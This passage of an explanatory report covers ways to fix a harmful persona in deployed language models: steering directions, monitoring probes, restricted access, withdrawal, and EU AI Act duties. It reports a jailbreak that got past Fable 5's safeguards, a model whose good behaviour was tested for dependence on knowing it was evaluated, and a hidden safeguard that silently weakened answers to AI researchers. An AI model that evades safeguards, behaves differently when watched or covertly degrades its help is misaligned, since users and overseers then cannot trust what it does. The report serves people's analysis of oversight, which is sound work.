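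In the second setting, the developer has published the weights and other companies host the model. The developer can publish a corrected weight file, or the direction with its layers and thresholds, but each host decides whether to adopt the correction. Swapping weight files is easy, while a run-time correction may need extra software. Anyone can test the published files, but a user can't directly see which version a host runs.

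In the third setting, people run downloaded copies on their own computers. The developer can replace the file on the download site with a corrected version, but existing copies stay as they are until their owners replace them. The developer may also hear of the fault late, because it receives no record of private use. Many owners have fine-tuned their copies, and they would have to repeat that training if they switched to the corrected file. Those who keep their own version may have to find the direction in it again.

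The share of an open-weight model's use that a fix reaches is

hosted share × part of hosted use that has the fix + private share × part of private use that has it.

Suppose 60% of an open-weight model's use goes through hosts and the other 40% happens on private computers. If hosts with three-quarters of the hosted use and a tenth of private users adopt the fix in the first month, the fix reaches 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 49% of use. These figures are invented, and a developer could not measure the real ones.

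| Setting | What the developer can change | How fast | Copies the fix reaches | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Activations, weights, filters, access | Hours for a prepared run-time correction; days or weeks for a retrained model or a new filter | All of them | The developer and the testers it admits; users see only answers |
| Open-weight model on a host | The published files and instructions | As soon as each host adopts them | Those of the hosts that adopt it | Anyone can test the files; only the host knows what it runs |
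| Downloaded copies | The file that new users download | When each owner replaces a copy, if ever | New downloads and copies that owners replace | Anyone with suitable hardware |

### Monitoring a closed model while it runs

A closed developer can use the direction to monitor the persona before a correction is ready. A probe measures the activations' component along the direction and raises a flag when it passes a limit. At one layer of a model like Llama-3.1-8B, this takes 4,096 multiplications per token, about a two-millionth of the model's computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, cites evidence that probes can detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than text classifiers.

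Detecting a fault can be easier than correcting it by steering. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes on models' activations to flag hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Steering did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probe did. The paper suggests a narrower use for probes, where software has to flag a problem before the model writes its first word.

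False alarms are also a problem when the fault is rare. Suppose the persona appears in one answer in 10,000, and a probe catches 95% of those answers but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million answers, it catches 95 of the 100 bad ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Blocking every flagged answer would annoy many users. The developer can instead replace flagged answers with another model's, so that a false alarm only makes the answer somewhat worse.

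Anthropic screens requests to its closed model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request in Anthropic's apps goes to a less capable Claude Opus model, and the user receives a notice. Programmers who use the model through its standard interface get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. A developer could use the same arrangement with a persona probe instead of classifiers for dangerous subjects.

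### Restricting or withdrawing it

A closed developer can also give different users different versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. OpenAI did something similar that month with GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The developer in the example could likewise correct the persona in the public version and leave it in a version for researchers who study misalignment.

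Restricted access works only while the weights stay secret. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

Taking the model offline is the most drastic option. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after what Bove (2026) called a fragile truce between the company and the administration (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

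The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says less capable models could find the same ones, and it had not found a harmful persona or any other fault that made it want to withdraw the model. The case still shows how completely a closed developer can withdraw a model. Withdrawal can also harm customers who have done nothing wrong, who in this case lost access for 19 days. If the model had been open-weight, people who already had the files could have gone on using it.

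The suspension also gives an idea of how fast a closed developer can add a safeguard. In under three weeks, Anthropic trained and deployed a classifier that the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A correction along a known direction could be quicker because it needs no new classifier, but it would still have to pass the acceptance test.

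### Steering in deployed products

None of these safeguards requires steering, because a probe or classifier can trigger a block without changing the model's activations. Among developers of leading closed models, Anthropic appears to have come closest to saying that it steers a deployed product. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original Fable 5 system card on a safeguard that made the model less useful to people building frontier language models. The card listed prompt changes, steering vectors and small sets of extra trained weights as example methods but did not specify which one was in use. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

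Anthropic replaced the first version within days. The revised system card says only that this version modified the model's capabilities at run time, which could describe any of the three methods. Anthropic may therefore have briefly used steering on Fable 5, but it has not confirmed this, and the purpose was to weaken the model on certain requests rather than to correct a fault.

Run-time corrections can also have side effects. According to the card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model. The company says the version it launched did not increase the distress.

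The use of steering in testing is much better documented. Anthropic's researchers steered Mythos 5 against its awareness of being graded, which changed how it communicated in coding tasks. They also suppressed its internal representation of being evaluated to find out how far its good behaviour depended on that representation. In both cases the researchers used steering as a measuring tool, and customers never used the steered model.

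OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o was also research. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes using such features as an early warning during training. It calls adding a single vector a "blunt instrument" and reports that steered answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly, while fine-tuning could change behaviour more subtly. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, argues on his blog that large laboratories have little reason to steer a model when they can train it, and that their customers can't steer it because they never see the activations.

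Smaller companies sell or publish steering as a feature. Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched a hosted service called Ember in December 2024. Ember let users directly control features of Llama 3.3 70B, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research site. A Latent Space podcast interview with Goodfire covers a production deployment at the Japanese company Rakuten separately from a live demonstration of steering, so the deployment is not evidence of steering in a product.

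Guide Labs went further by building steering into its own model. *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents the released model, whose users can suppress or strengthen a concept while it runs. Guide Labs claims that this can replace thousands of safety training examples. These companies offer steering as a product feature that customers control. No leading developer has clearly said that it steers a closed model to correct a persona for everyone, which would be a different use.

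### What users of a closed model cannot see or change

Users could not tell when the first Fable 5 safeguard was affecting an answer. A researcher who asked for help with training software could get a deliberately weakened answer and take it for the model's best. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics discovered the practice in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected that Anthropic could secretly take away tools he needed for his work.

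Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports Anthropic's explanation for making the safeguard invisible. Users can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until the warning disappears, it said, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could be narrower, so the company could release it quickly with very few false alarms. But Anthropic called this choice the wrong tradeoff, apologised and made the safeguard visible.

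The same choice would arise with a hidden correction to a persona. Few people would object to a correction that only stopped malicious answers, but if the direction also affected fictional villains, novelists would get duller characters without knowing why. Telling users that a correction exists would let them report the problem, and the developer could do this without revealing the direction or the threshold.

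Outsiders can examine what a developer writes about its safeguards more easily than the safeguards themselves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compares the card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its stated aim was to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not to evaluate the models. Some outsiders do test the safeguards themselves. Anthropic reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards before and after the new classifier. Customers still have to rely on tests they can't repeat on the model's internals.

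Users also can't fix a fault that the provider decides to leave alone. If Fable 5's classifier flags a harmless debugging request, a programmer can reword it or use another model, but can't adjust the classifier. A hospital using a closed model that is needlessly cautious about medicine can't measure or weaken the model's refusal direction, though it can add an instruction.

### What other people can do with open weights

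Open weights let outsiders check whether a developer's explanation of a fault is right. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its search of GPT-4o, but Vetter and colleagues found comparable persona features in four open-weight models, including some that caused misalignment although their activation had not risen much in training. OpenAI also points researchers to misaligned open-weight models that Turner and colleagues published. Results from those models might not hold for GPT-4o, but they can show whether a method works outside the laboratory that invented it.

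People other than the developer can also publish a correction. If the developer in the example went out of business, a university group could still find the persona direction, test an edit and upload the corrected model. Users would have to decide whether to trust the group, which is easier if it publishes the direction and the test so others can repeat the work.

Directions can also help tailor a model to a particular setting. Goodfire's *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* claims that an engineer can give a customer-service assistant its own brand voice in minutes, where fine-tuning would have taken months. But Goodfire sells this technology, and AxBench found that a plain instruction often works better than steering a feature. Steering makes more sense when an instruction has failed, for example when a hospital's model keeps refusing questions about overdoses.

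Anyone who makes such a change takes on the developer's job of testing it. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues audited vectors made with contrastive activation addition, a widely used method. Across model families and sizes, the vectors consistently changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, with a larger effect on simple template-based attacks. A hospital that adjusts its model's tone with a steering vector should therefore repeat the jailbreak tests as well as read a few answers.

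With open weights, a developer can also adapt a detector to a modified model. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests a detector called ICS, which uses a difference in means to judge whether a text complies with a set of rules. The researchers used ten fresh pairs of examples to refit it to nine models and several fine-tuned versions. Its accuracy stayed within 0.007 of its accuracy on the base model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A ready-made guard model is a separate network, so it does not adapt to the model it guards. Guard models do well on ordinary safety detection, but one, WildGuard, flagged 75% of a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful. A host could refit a persona probe in the same way after each update, although the paper did not test personas.

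### Fine-tuning services and hosts

Some closed developers offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies training examples, and the developer trains a private version and keeps its weights. This gives the customer some of the freedom an open-weight model would, including the ability to cause damage. A law firm whose examples contain bad advice could unintentionally end up with a misaligned model. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, the developer can check the examples, test the finished model and refuse to serve it.

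One correction may not work for every customer's fine-tuned model. When OpenAI steered its misaligned models away from the persona feature, misalignment almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. A service could therefore measure the persona feature after each training job and, if it is too active, offer the short retraining on good examples described earlier.

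Correcting the shared model does not guarantee that customers' fine-tuned versions of it will behave correctly. Glass and colleagues say their findings on fine-tuning are relevant to closed providers that sell it, since a customer's data can bring back a suppressed behaviour. A provider with 10,000 private versions can install a weight edit in all of them, but it has to retest each one. It also has to decide whether to change models that customers have already approved for use. A hospital, for example, might not accept an unannounced change even if it is an improvement.

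A service that hosts an open-weight model can do nearly everything technical that a closed developer can. It can install probes and caps, screen requests, close accounts, and withdraw a faulty version within the day. But it doesn't know how the developer trained the model, and a service that hosts hundreds of models is unlikely to study each one in depth.

The host's customers can see no more of the model's activations than customers of a closed service can. But they can partly check whether the host has changed the model by running the published weights elsewhere and comparing the answers. If the host's version refuses many more requests than the published one with the same instructions and settings, the host has probably changed it. They can also move to another host of the same model.

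### Responsibility under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists duties to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there.

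An open-weight developer is exempt from some of these duties if the licence is free and open-source, the model brings in no money, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developer then need not supply the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative, but still needs a copyright policy and training summary. A developer that publishes weights but restricts their use does not qualify for the exemption.

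The Act has no open-source exemption for models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. It presumes that a model is in this category if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, including fines, but models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

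The developer's duties in the example therefore depend heavily on the model's size. Below the systemic-risk threshold and under a free licence, none of the duties listed requires the developer to tell hosts about the persona. Above the threshold, if the persona created a systemic risk, the developer would have to include it in its risk assessment and act on it, but this duty would not give the developer a way to change downloaded copies. A corrected version would not legally be a new model because, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the original provider's later changes belong to the same model's lifecycle.

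A fine-tuner or host who edits a model along a direction will almost never become a provider under the European Commission's main test, which is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original model's training compute is unknown, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

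A rough calculation shows how far below these limits an edit falls. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter. To find a direction in a model with 8 billion parameters from 256 prompts of 100 tokens each, the model has to read 25,600 tokens:

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 25,600 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations.

The lower limit, a third of 10²³, is about 80 million times larger. Adding an acceptance test of 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each raises the total to about 8 × 10¹⁶, and the limit is still about 400,000 times larger than that. Changing the weights adds very little to the total.

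Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the underlying legal test as whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, judged case by case. The one-third compute limit only creates a presumption. Removing a malicious persona would hardly count as such a change. Removing the refusals of a highly capable model might increase its systemic risk considerably, yet it can take just as little computing. The Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and names only the compute test, so someone who removes refusals this way would probably stay outside the provider rules. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

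If a modifier did become a provider, its duties would normally cover only the modification, such as documenting the change and any new training data. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier has to meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A small company would find that very demanding, so what counts as a significant change matters most for the models where an edit that takes little compute could do the most harm.

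### How this affects the decision to release weights

The argument for releasing weights is that more people can then use directions to find and fix faults. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic's hidden safeguard affected few users, but focuses on the small group among them who help spread and understand AI. A mistaken or self-serving correction can last a long time if nobody outside the company can examine it. Open weights also protect users from losing a model because its provider or a government withdraws it.

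The case against releasing weights is that a fault found afterwards will remain in some copies permanently, and that someone can reverse any correction. Platforms can help a little. According to the International AI Safety Report, cited by WXXI News, sites such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained for harmful purposes, but it can be hard to tell legitimate from malicious uses once weights are public. Removing a listing also doesn't affect copies that people already have.

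How much each argument matters depends on the behaviour. Few people are likely to want a malicious persona back, so the developer mainly needs to tell owners about the fix. If the fix makes a model refuse dangerous requests, only control over access can keep it in place. A closed developer has that control, though jailbreaks and stolen weights can still defeat it.

A developer that plans to publish its weights can get some of both advantages by running the model as a closed service first. In the example, the fault appeared after a week. A month of closed service would have let the developer find the direction, edit the weights and repeat the acceptance test before anyone downloaded a copy. Outside researchers would have had to wait a month for the weights, and any faults that only they would notice would have gone undetected until after release.
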